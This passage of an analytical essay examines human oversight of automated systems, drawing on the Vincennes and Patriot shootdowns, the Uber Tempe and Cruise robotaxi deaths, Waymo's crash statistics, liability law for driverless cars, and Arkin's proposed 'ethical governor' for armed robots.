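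Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* offers another explanation, that the captain asked about the contact using its old track number, which the computer had since reassigned to a descending Navy jet. Investigators ruled out two aircraft sharing the airliner's new number, but that doesn't exclude confusion over the old one. They also recorded that an operator called up the old number for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. If this account is right, part of the fault lay in how the system labeled its accurate data.

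The captain had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, much longer than the Tornado crew had. One officer stood up and suggested the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. Investigators thought he might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system.

Another operator in the Patriot control station in Kuwait would have seen the same symbol and the same absence of a reply as the rest of the crew. The crew needed a working transponder on the aircraft or a better link to headquarters. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was available, but the people whose job was to interpret it gave the captain a false account.

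### The argument from speed

Defenders of automatic fire argue that people cannot always act fast enough to save those in a missile's path. Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. None of the missiles caused loss of life or damage to the coalition. The missiles were fairly slow, but their short range and the possibility of chemical warheads made interception harder. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews did not fire at six other missiles because of where they were likely to land.

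If an incoming missile would kill 20 people and a wrong shot would kill two airmen, the decision threshold is only about 9%, meaning that firing would save lives on average if the chance that the target is a missile is higher than that. In Iraq, nine of the 11 engagements (82%) were correct. A rule that made crews wait for certainty could therefore cause more deaths than it prevented. United States rules on autonomous weapons exempt some defensive systems for similar reasons.

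But the argument for speed is strongest for ballistic missiles, particularly when many arrive at once. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had time to wait, and waiting would probably have corrected the error. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would call for a largely automatic system, but found that design a poor match for a war with thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon weapons-testing chief, told the Los Angeles Times that if crews couldn't tell a missile from an airplane they needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement".

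### When a veto is real

A person has a real veto over a machine if they could realistically stop it from making a mistake. This requires enough time, evidence independent of the machine's own classification, the authority to refuse, and a default that limits harm if nobody acts.

How much time a person needs depends on what they can do with it. A minute could have saved the Tornado if the Patriot crew had used it to wait or had a good link to headquarters. The captain of the Vincennes had longer, but he was also directing a gun battle. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that the captain actually had less than a minute to decide.

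Independent evidence must be able to show that the machine, or the crew, is wrong. Before firing, the captain of the Vincennes asked his task force commander to agree. The commander told him to warn the aircraft and then agreed, but he had no usable live data link and couldn't check the identification. His approval carried a senior officer's authority but added no information about the plane.

Training can also undermine an operator's authority to refuse. The rules of engagement allowed the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to fire in self-defense, but the crew had been trained to trust the system's classification, which encourages automation bias. Hawley reports that an Army board criticized Patriot training for relying on "rote drills" at the expense of judgment. Breaking Defense (2017) quotes his view that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully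 automated system". CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and argues that different organizations can handle similar technology in different ways.

Choosing the default is the hardest part, because holding fire is dangerous if the missile is real. Putting the launchers on standby was a sensible way to try to make holding fire the default, but it failed because the order to prepare the launchers also released them to fire. Separate commands would have given the director the second look that commanders wanted. Judging by the record of that war, waiting was the better choice for supposed anti-radiation missiles, although the battery's own crew would have borne the risk.

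The default on the Vincennes was to treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the captain "never received the clear evidence" he needed to conclude otherwise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Crowe doubted that the false altitude report had been decisive, since a climbing aircraft could still attack, but Crist thought it might have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner, because the captain was waiting for proof that it was harmless.

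### What changed and who answered

The Defense Science Board called for more operator control over Patriots, better communication between air defense systems and safe return corridors for aircraft. It also wanted repairs to Mode 4, which had performed poorly in many training exercises. The Army developed a software update to address many of the problems found in Iraq, and Hawley's team worked on training and the design of operator controls. British commanders recommended an IFF check after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army still had not fully grasped how the Patriot's task differed from Safeguard's.

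For Aegis, investigators recommended a way to show altitude on the large display. They could identify the problem because the ship's tapes recorded both the sensor data and the operators' actions. Records of the Patriot incidents were less complete, and the Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the public summary of the F/A-18 inquiry said soldiers had violated launch procedures but gave no details.

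Nobody on the Vincennes faced discipline. Crist issued a letter of censure to the captain's air-threat adviser for failing to check his information, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Investigators held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly near a battle. The United States said it would offer the victims' families compensation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

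US Central Command blamed the downing of the Tornado on a transponder failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. No one had been charged or disciplined when the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported the finding. The Ministry of Defence listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and how the Army was using it.

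In the F/A-18 case, the Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that operators may become "designated scapegoats" for systems they can't reasonably understand or control. The director did give a dangerous order, but others had left the batteries in automatic mode and failed to cover known classification faults in crew training. Tests had revealed those faults before the war, so there were people who could have foreseen such an accident, though most of them were not in the control station when it happened. The Patriot deaths therefore don't fit the strict definition of a responsibility gap.

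## Driverless cars: the Tempe and San Francisco collisions

A driverless car, like a Patriot battery, can kill people who never chose to rely on it. It scans the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Software classifies each detected object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or something else, predicts where it will go and plans a path around it, with help from a stored map. Nobody approves each maneuver, although a person in the driver's seat or at a remote center may be able to step in. Investigators have published detailed accounts of collisions in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023. In both, the sensors detected the victim but the software misinterpreted the data.

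### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of wrong guesses

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software was approaching at about 45 miles an hour. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, making her the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

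The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
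|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path, so the software plans to steer around it |
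| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, with no room to steer around it; a one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel |

No sensor failed, but the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object that was either standing still or traveling along the next lane, as a car or bicycle normally would. Uber later changed the software to keep that record. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the revised system would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

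Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required very hard or abrupt braking, the software held back for a second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. It did not warn the driver that the delay had begun. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software only sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car had already slowed by a few miles an hour by then, but only because it was approaching a right turn.

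A delay can make sense if the danger often passes without treatment, as MADIT-RIT found with some fast heart rhythms. In Tempe, the delay took up most of the 1.2 seconds left before the collision. Uber had considered the risks of braking unnecessarily and relied on a person to handle real emergencies.

The Volvo also came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched both off whenever its software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfectly working sensors.

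### The safety driver and the company

Uber required Vasquez to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Six seconds before the impact, she looked down toward the center console, where she had put her phone, and she looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the collision. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had no independent view of their target, but Vasquez could have watched the road herself.

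Vasquez's inattention was easy to predict. She had completed the same route in self-driving mode 73 times, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. People tend to stop watching a machine that almost never requires them to intervene, an effect the NTSB calls automation complacency. On this trip, she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Fortune reports that less than five months earlier, Uber had reduced the safety drivers in each car from two to one. Its self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

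The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's poor oversight of testing. NTSB reports don't assign legal blame, and courts may not use them as evidence in claims for damages.

Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. Prosecutors ended their criminal investigation of Uber in March 2019 and later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offense, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

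*Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a legal study of driverless cars and autonomous weapons, treats the Tempe case as typical of a tendency to blame users rather than developers. It proposes holding programmers criminally responsible for a risk if they could understand and foresee it and dealing with it was part of their job. People often cross roads away from crosswalks, so the risk in Tempe was foreseeable. Proving that one engineer's choice caused the death would have been harder, because many people had worked on the software and an attentive safety driver might have prevented the collision.

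### San Francisco: the wrong side of the car

On October 2, 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was driving through San Francisco. A woman walked into a crosswalk against the signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi braked, struck the woman at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

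The engineering firm Exponent examined the car's data in a technical review that Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators. It traced the car's second movement to an error in locating the woman and a mistake in the stored map. The software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to determine which part of the car had been in a collision. Just before the impact, the lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the software pulled the car over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.

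A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because her body obstructed it, which made the wheels turn at different speeds and triggered a fault response. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

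A bystander could have corrected the software's error in a few words, but the car moved before anyone could speak. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the investigators' separate timelines and found that Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already pulling over. They could see and hear what was happening, but Koopman found no sign that they called an ambulance. A bystander called one about two minutes after the collision.

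Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff before moving. The threshold formula supports this. The benefit of clearing a traffic lane slightly sooner is small compared with the harm of driving on with a person underneath. If the harm is 1,000 times as large as the benefit, the car should move only if the chance that nobody is underneath exceeds 99.9%. The car had just hit an object that its own emergency rules treated as a possible pedestrian, so an estimate that high was not justified. Koopman suspects that Cruise chose this design partly because of public anger over stalled robotaxis that had blocked streets.

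### Could the robotaxi have avoided her?

Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, and Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if the software had ordered braking by then. The software gave the order 0.25 seconds before the impact.

Koopman starts nearly five seconds before the impact, when the software's predictions for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them. The software ignored this because it checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's path. The Nissan then struck her in full view of the robotaxi's cameras, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and the robotaxi continued at about the same speed. Earlier, it had accelerated while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk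 to take care and reduce speed or otherwise protect the person.

Koopman adds that Exponent's review applies inconsistent standards. It excuses the car's acceleration toward the crosswalk on the grounds that the software could confidently predict an empty lane, but excuses the late braking by comparing the car with an ordinary human driver. Koopman has the stronger argument, because companies promote driverless cars partly for their wide field of view and fast reactions, and both should have helped once a collision had happened in the next lane.

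### A complete recording and an incomplete account

The robotaxi's nine cameras recorded the whole event, but Cruise controlled the recording. A law firm that investigated for Cruise found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. At those meetings, Cruise representatives played or tried to play a 45-second video and, in the firm's account, let it "speak for itself." They didn't mention the dragging to state or federal regulators, and internet problems may have kept those regulators from seeing it clearly in the video. Journalists saw a shorter clip that left out the dragging. The law firm found no proof that anyone had meant to deceive the regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

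California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision. The chief executive resigned and nine executives lost their jobs, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also recalled 950 cars. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The fine was for the false report, not for the design that led the car to drag the woman along the street. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

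### Why a clean record proves so little

Before October 2023, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. That distance is far too short to show whether a fleet kills fewer people than human drivers do. If people on American roads die at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, an equally deadly fleet would have about a 95% chance of covering five million miles without a death.

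The required distance follows from the same reasoning. If deaths occur independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−λm). To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, its operator needs a deathless distance so long that a fleet with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λm) equal to 0.05 gives

m = −ln 0.05 / λ = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

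Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published this calculation in 2016. A death raises the distance a fleet must drive to demonstrate its safety, but doesn't prove the fleet unsafe. By the same method, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two needs about 578 million.

The calculation also assumes that the fleet's risk stays the same while the cars accumulate the miles. Companies update their software often, and an update that removes one fault may introduce another. The 50,000 trips that Uber's test cars had made along the Tempe route provided little evidence of how the cars would respond to a person with a bicycle in the middle of the road at night, because on most trips they had presumably not encountered one.

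### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo publishes some results only as differences and percentages, and the counts in the first three rows below are calculated from those.

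| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic counts in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's analysts excluded freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They counted crashes regardless of fault. The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that federal regulators require, and the company publishes the report numbers so that outsiders can repeat the analysis.

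Some flaws in this comparison probably make Waymo look worse than it is. Federal estimates suggest that people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this in the figures for any injury but not in those for serious injuries or airbags, so human drivers may have had more of those crashes than the table shows. Other limits are more troubling. The count of serious crashes can omit cases for which Waymo hasn't yet obtained a police report, and the comparison excludes crashes between others that a Waymo car helped cause without being hit. Analysts also caution that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so a good record there is weak evidence of how safely they would drive on a country road in snow.

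Even so, the gap between 3 serious crashes and an expected 58 is far too large to be luck, and correcting these flaws would be unlikely to reverse it. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer crashes with serious injuries, but they haven't driven far enough for a firm conclusion about deaths alone. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, an average American fleet would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. That rate is also a rough guide for city streets, since it includes rural roads and freeways, and Waymo's main table combines deaths with serious injuries.

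People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. On August 7, 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to a police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). As in the 2023 San Francisco collision, a human driver hit the pedestrian first. Cruise's chief executive had called that sequence an "extremely rare event," but a large enough fleet will encounter rare events repeatedly.

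Comparable public figures for other robotaxi fleets are scarce. On Waymo's safety page, David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that insurers fund, praises the company for releasing detailed crash and mileage data. He hopes that other companies will do the same. Until they do, a city considering another company's cars can't use Waymo's results to judge their safety.

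### Would fewer deaths be enough?

In *Autonomised harming*, the philosopher Linda Eggert (2023) asks whether it would be justified to let driverless cars decide whom to harm if they killed fewer people. She compares a world in which people suffer more harm but can punish wrongdoers and obtain compensation with one in which they suffer less harm but nobody is accountable for it. Eggert thinks accountability is valuable in itself, so the accountable world would be better if both contained the same amount of harm. But she says it would seem "fetishistic" to prefer more harm just so that someone could answer for it. In her view, accountability matters because people have a right not to be harmed, and preventing the harm respects that right more fully than compensating them afterward.

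She also points out that compensation doesn't depend on blame. A company or an insurer can owe a victim money even if no person did anything culpable, so a responsibility gap would rule out punishment but not compensation.

Eggert raises two further problems that a lower death toll doesn't settle. Driverless cars would spare people whom drunk or tired drivers would have killed, but they would also kill some people who would otherwise have survived. Software also can't understand that a person's life matters or want to do the right thing, and Eggert believes people owe it to one another to entrust moral judgments only to those who can.

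The strongest reply to the worry about different victims is that nobody knows in advance who they will be. If driverless cars lower the risk for everyone, each person has a reason to accept them beforehand, including those who are later harmed. Eggert outlines a similar justification in a note, based on risks that people would reasonably accept because they stand to benefit. The argument would not justify a fleet that reduced total injuries but endangered pedestrians to protect its passengers, because pedestrians would have no reason to accept it. According to Waymo's figures, injuries to pedestrians fell at least as sharply as injuries overall, so its cars seem to meet the condition of lowering the risk for everyone in the cities where they drive.

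How much a machine's lack of moral understanding matters depends on the decision. Eggert herself says it could be decisive in criminal sentencing but is no objection to a machine that sorts recycling. Braking for someone in the road requires good perception and prediction, but very little weighing of one person's rights against another's, and human drivers usually do it by reflex. The case for letting machines drive is therefore strong if there is good evidence that they lower the risk.

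A lower total number of deaths doesn't excuse a death that a company could easily have prevented. Even if Uber's cars had saved 100 people elsewhere, that would not have justified software that didn't account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

### When a collision is unavoidable

Moral judgment matters more in the dilemmas that philosophers have imagined for driverless cars, such as a choice between hitting a child and hitting an elderly person. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry issued 20 rules for automated driving. Under these rules, if a collision is unavoidable, the software may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, or offset one victim against another. The commission said, however, that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable. People who create a traffic risk may not sacrifice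 those who have no part in it. The commission thought that true dilemmas depend too much on the circumstances for programmers to settle them in advance. Germany wrote the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics into law in 2021.

Eggert explains why rules for cars might be stricter than rules for people. Someone who could save five strangers only by dying is usually permitted to refuse. But a government has to value every citizen's life equally, so it may have to forbid a car from favoring its passenger in ways that the passenger would be permitted to favor themselves.

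Neither collision required a choice of whom to harm. Uber's software kept switching between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle and as a bicycle, so it could not have estimated her age. Earlier braking would have protected her, and staying still would have protected the woman in San Francisco, without sacrificing anyone else. The German ban therefore probably reduces safety very little, and it spares engineers from collecting personal data that there is no good reason to use in a car.

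### Driver, owner or company

Holding a driver responsible, as Arizona did with Vasquez, gives the driver a reason to pay attention. But it also punishes people for failing at a task that humans are known to do badly, and it doesn't work if the driver's seat is empty. Since July 2026, California law has therefore allowed police to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

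Under German law, a vehicle's keeper, who is usually its owner, must have insurance and is liable for injuries even if nobody was at fault, so a victim doesn't have to prove what went wrong inside the software. The 2021 law also requires a human "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles, who can switch off the system remotely or approve a maneuver it proposes. A supervisor might have helped in San Francisco, but only if the car had waited for approval. But an owner can't repair a faulty prediction model, and the manufacturer pays only if the owner's insurer can recover the money from it.

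Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more of the duty on a company. Before a car may legally drive itself, the government must authorize it and a named company must take responsibility for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is then immune from prosecution for most offenses arising from the driving. That person must still take over when the car gives proper warning, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

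Naming a company in advance narrows the responsibility gap because the company that answers for the driving can also change the software or withdraw the cars. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give regulators false safety information or withhold required information, with heavier penalties if a death or serious injury results. A company that left out a fact as important as a Cruise car dragging a pedestrian could be prosecuted. But the Act protects users only in authorized cars, so a safety driver testing an experimental car on a British road, as Vasquez was doing in Arizona, could still be prosecuted.

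The UK Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The Act's safety principles must aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average human driver, the benchmark for Waymo's figures, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

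## The ethical governor: a proposal to build the laws of war into a weapon

Germany's ethics commission doubted that programmers could settle a car's rare moral dilemmas in advance. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to settle similar dilemmas in advance for armed robots, which would face them routinely. Between 2007 and 2009 he and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor", software meant to stop such a robot from launching attacks that broke the laws of war. The US Army gave the project a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to Communications of the ACM. The team tested a prototype only in simulation, and Arkin later called the work "baby-steps".

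The governor was one part of a larger design. The original report's abstract, which appears in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007), also mentions behavior with ethical limits built in from the start, and a rough counterpart to emotions.

### The case for a fearless robot

Arkin (2010), in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that robots could break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait or move closer when a target is unclear, while a soldier may shoot first to survive. It feels no anger or fear, and it could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and combine reports from many sources faster than a person could. Engineers could also design it to avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that may have misled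 the crew of the Vincennes. A robot working beside soldiers could report their crimes, which might deter some soldiers from committing them.

For the human side of the comparison, Arkin relies heavily on a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property needlessly. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not say they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent civilian. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

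The figures are troubling, but they cover attitudes and mostly lesser abuses, so they don't measure how often soldiers kill unlawfully. Fear and anger also don't explain every wrongful death. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming at them, and an uncrewed battery could have waited despite the risk, as Arkin suggests. But the false classification came from a computer, so neither fear nor anger caused it.

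### How the governor works

Arkin named the governor after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the robot's ordinary control software and the weapon. Whenever the control software proposes an attack, the governor goes through the following steps.

1. It checks that someone has authorized lethal force, that there is a military need for it and that a person has accepted responsibility.
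2. It checks the identification of the target. The robot's perception software supplies a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty, λ. This must reach a threshold, τ, that people set before the mission. If it doesn't, the robot may not fire, but it could maneuver for a better look.
3. It converts sensor readings, maps and outside reports into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
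4. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. If even one applies, the attack stops. In one simulation, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.
5. It looks for an obligation, usually an order for that mission to attack targets of that kind. At least one must apply.
6. It estimates collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. It searches through the available weapons and the points from which the robot could release them, discards any option that would break a prohibition, and compares the predicted harm with the most that people have allowed for a target of that importance.
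7. It releases the weapon or suppresses the attack. After a suppression, it reports which rule was responsible, so that the robot or a human commander can make a new plan.

If D means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions, O₁ to Oₙ are the obligations, and P means that the search has found an acceptable weapon and release point, then the robot may fire only if

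D and not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ) and P.

Prohibitions from the laws of war go into a permanent store, and changing them requires special permission under a two-key system. The rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when it may fire, go into a temporary store for each mission.

The governor therefore holds fire by default, unlike a defibrillator, which treats a fast heartbeat unless some test gives a reason not to. A robot with a governor may not attack merely because nothing forbids it. It must also have an obligation to attack, and Arkin's chapter in *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a collection from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), explains that this obligation must come from a human commander.

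The logic is less cautious about bystanders than about targets. If the robot can't identify its target, it holds fire. But if its sensors and map both miss a nearby hospital, it has no statement about a hospital to check against the list of prohibitions, and the attack may go ahead.

The certainty threshold τ serves as the decision threshold in the formula p > C / (B + C). People have to choose τ because the governor doesn't calculate it from the harms at stake. They also have to trust λ, which will be too high if the base rate is lower than in the setting where engineers tuned the perception software.

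### A convoy beside a hospital

In another of the team's simulations, a drone finds a small enemy convoy inside a zone where it may attack. There is a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a stopped taxi to the south. The targets in the area have a military importance of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, which allows a low level of civilian harm but not a medium one.

The control software proposes an attack. The drone has identified the convoy with enough certainty, no prohibition applies, and the mission's rules require it to attack enemy convoys. The governor begins its search with the most effective weapon on board, a 500-pound bomb with a 90% chance of destroying the convoy. It rejects release points from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building, finds one from which it would damage neither, and permits the attack, although the blast may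 kill the people in the taxi.

The team invented the weapon statistics for the demonstration, but they expose a weakness in the method. The search stops at the first weapon whose predicted harm falls within the limit. The drone also carried four Hellfire missiles, each with a 20% chance of destroying the convoy. A missile endangered civilians within 20 feet, while the bomb endangered them within 2,000 feet. If each shot were independent, four missiles would have had about a 59% chance of success and might have spared the taxi. The duty to take precautions still applies when the expected harm is already below a limit. Lawyers could disagree about whether four missiles were a feasible substitute for one bomb, but the prototype did not assess this.

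Before takeoff, somebody had rated the convoy's importance as 2, which allowed the governor to accept a bomb that could kill the people in the taxi. With a rating of 1, no civilian harm would have been acceptable, so the governor would have rejected the bomb and tried the missiles.

### What each duty requires a machine to know

The simulation supplied every fact the governor needed. A robot in a real war would have to get these facts from its sensors, from data loaded beforehand, or from a commander whose plans may change during the flight.

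| Duty and fact | What sensors can supply | What people can load beforehand | What depends on current plans and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction: status | Uniforms, weapons, vehicle types | Enemy equipment, local customs about carrying arms | Which groups have joined or left the fighting |
| Distinction: conduct | Movement, gunfire | Descriptions of hostile acts | Whether an act forms part of an enemy operation |
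| Distinction: surrender or injury | A white flag, a motionless body | Agreed surrender signals | News of a surrender or ceasefire |
| Proportionality: civilian harm | People and vehicles in view | Maps, uses of buildings, blast data | Evacuations and returning residents |
| Proportionality: military advantage | Very little | A provisional ranking of targets | Nearly all of it |
| Precautions: alternatives | Other angles of attack | Properties of the weapons on board | Other units, other targets and whether the attack can wait |

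Cameras are better suited to identifying objects than to working out what those objects mean. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, points out that a robot hunting armen men must first tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Even if it correctly identifies a rifle, the man carrying it may not be a fighter, because men in many war zones carry weapons as a matter of honor. Peacekeepers carry them too, and towns put disused tanks in playgrounds. People can load some of this local knowledge into the robot beforehand, but only if they think to include it.

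Surrender and injury are harder to recognize. Armies could agree on an electronic beacon for people who want to surrender, but an unconscious soldier can't switch one on, and may look just like a soldier lying in ambush. A warship whose crew needs every hand to keep it afloat is no longer a threat, though its radar and heat signatures may not have changed. The governor has a rule that reclassifies a wounded or surrendering enemy as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner, but it works only if the perception software has already recognized the wound or the surrender.

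Of the information the governor needs, military advantage is the hardest to get from a sensor. Sparrow explains that it depends on where each side's forces are, how the enemy is likely to respond, what other means could achieve the same purpose and whether another chance to attack will come. A bridge that matters in the morning may be worthless as a target by the afternoon if the enemy has already crossed it. Arkin's prototype reduced all this to a ranking from 1 to 5. The design also called for intelligence from the Global Information Grid, a US military data network, which could keep the ranking up to date. Without that link, the robot would have to act on the commander's last judgment, however old, and would lose much of the information advantage that Arkin expects robots to have over soldiers.

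### Sharkey's objection and Arkin's answer

Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption of their research. The roboticist Noel Sharkey thinks the proposal fails because of this assumption, since he doubts that sensors can tell fighters from civilians. Bellaby also reports Sharkey's warnings that such sensors are easy to fool, and that choosing a weapon for a known target is simple compared with the "endless" questions a commander must weigh.

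Arkin concedes much of this. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he says that "profound technological challenges" remain, including identifying targets and recognizing people who are out of the fight. He sees no fundamental scientific barrier to solving them, but doesn't expect a solution soon. In the meantime he would rely on "bounded morality", meaning that a robot has to meet moral standards only in the narrow situations engineers designed it for. Arkin (2015) suggests clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarized zone. He would use robots alongside soldiers and in wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians than in a counterinsurgency. He also supports a moratorium on deployment until researchers find out whether the humanitarian benefits are real.

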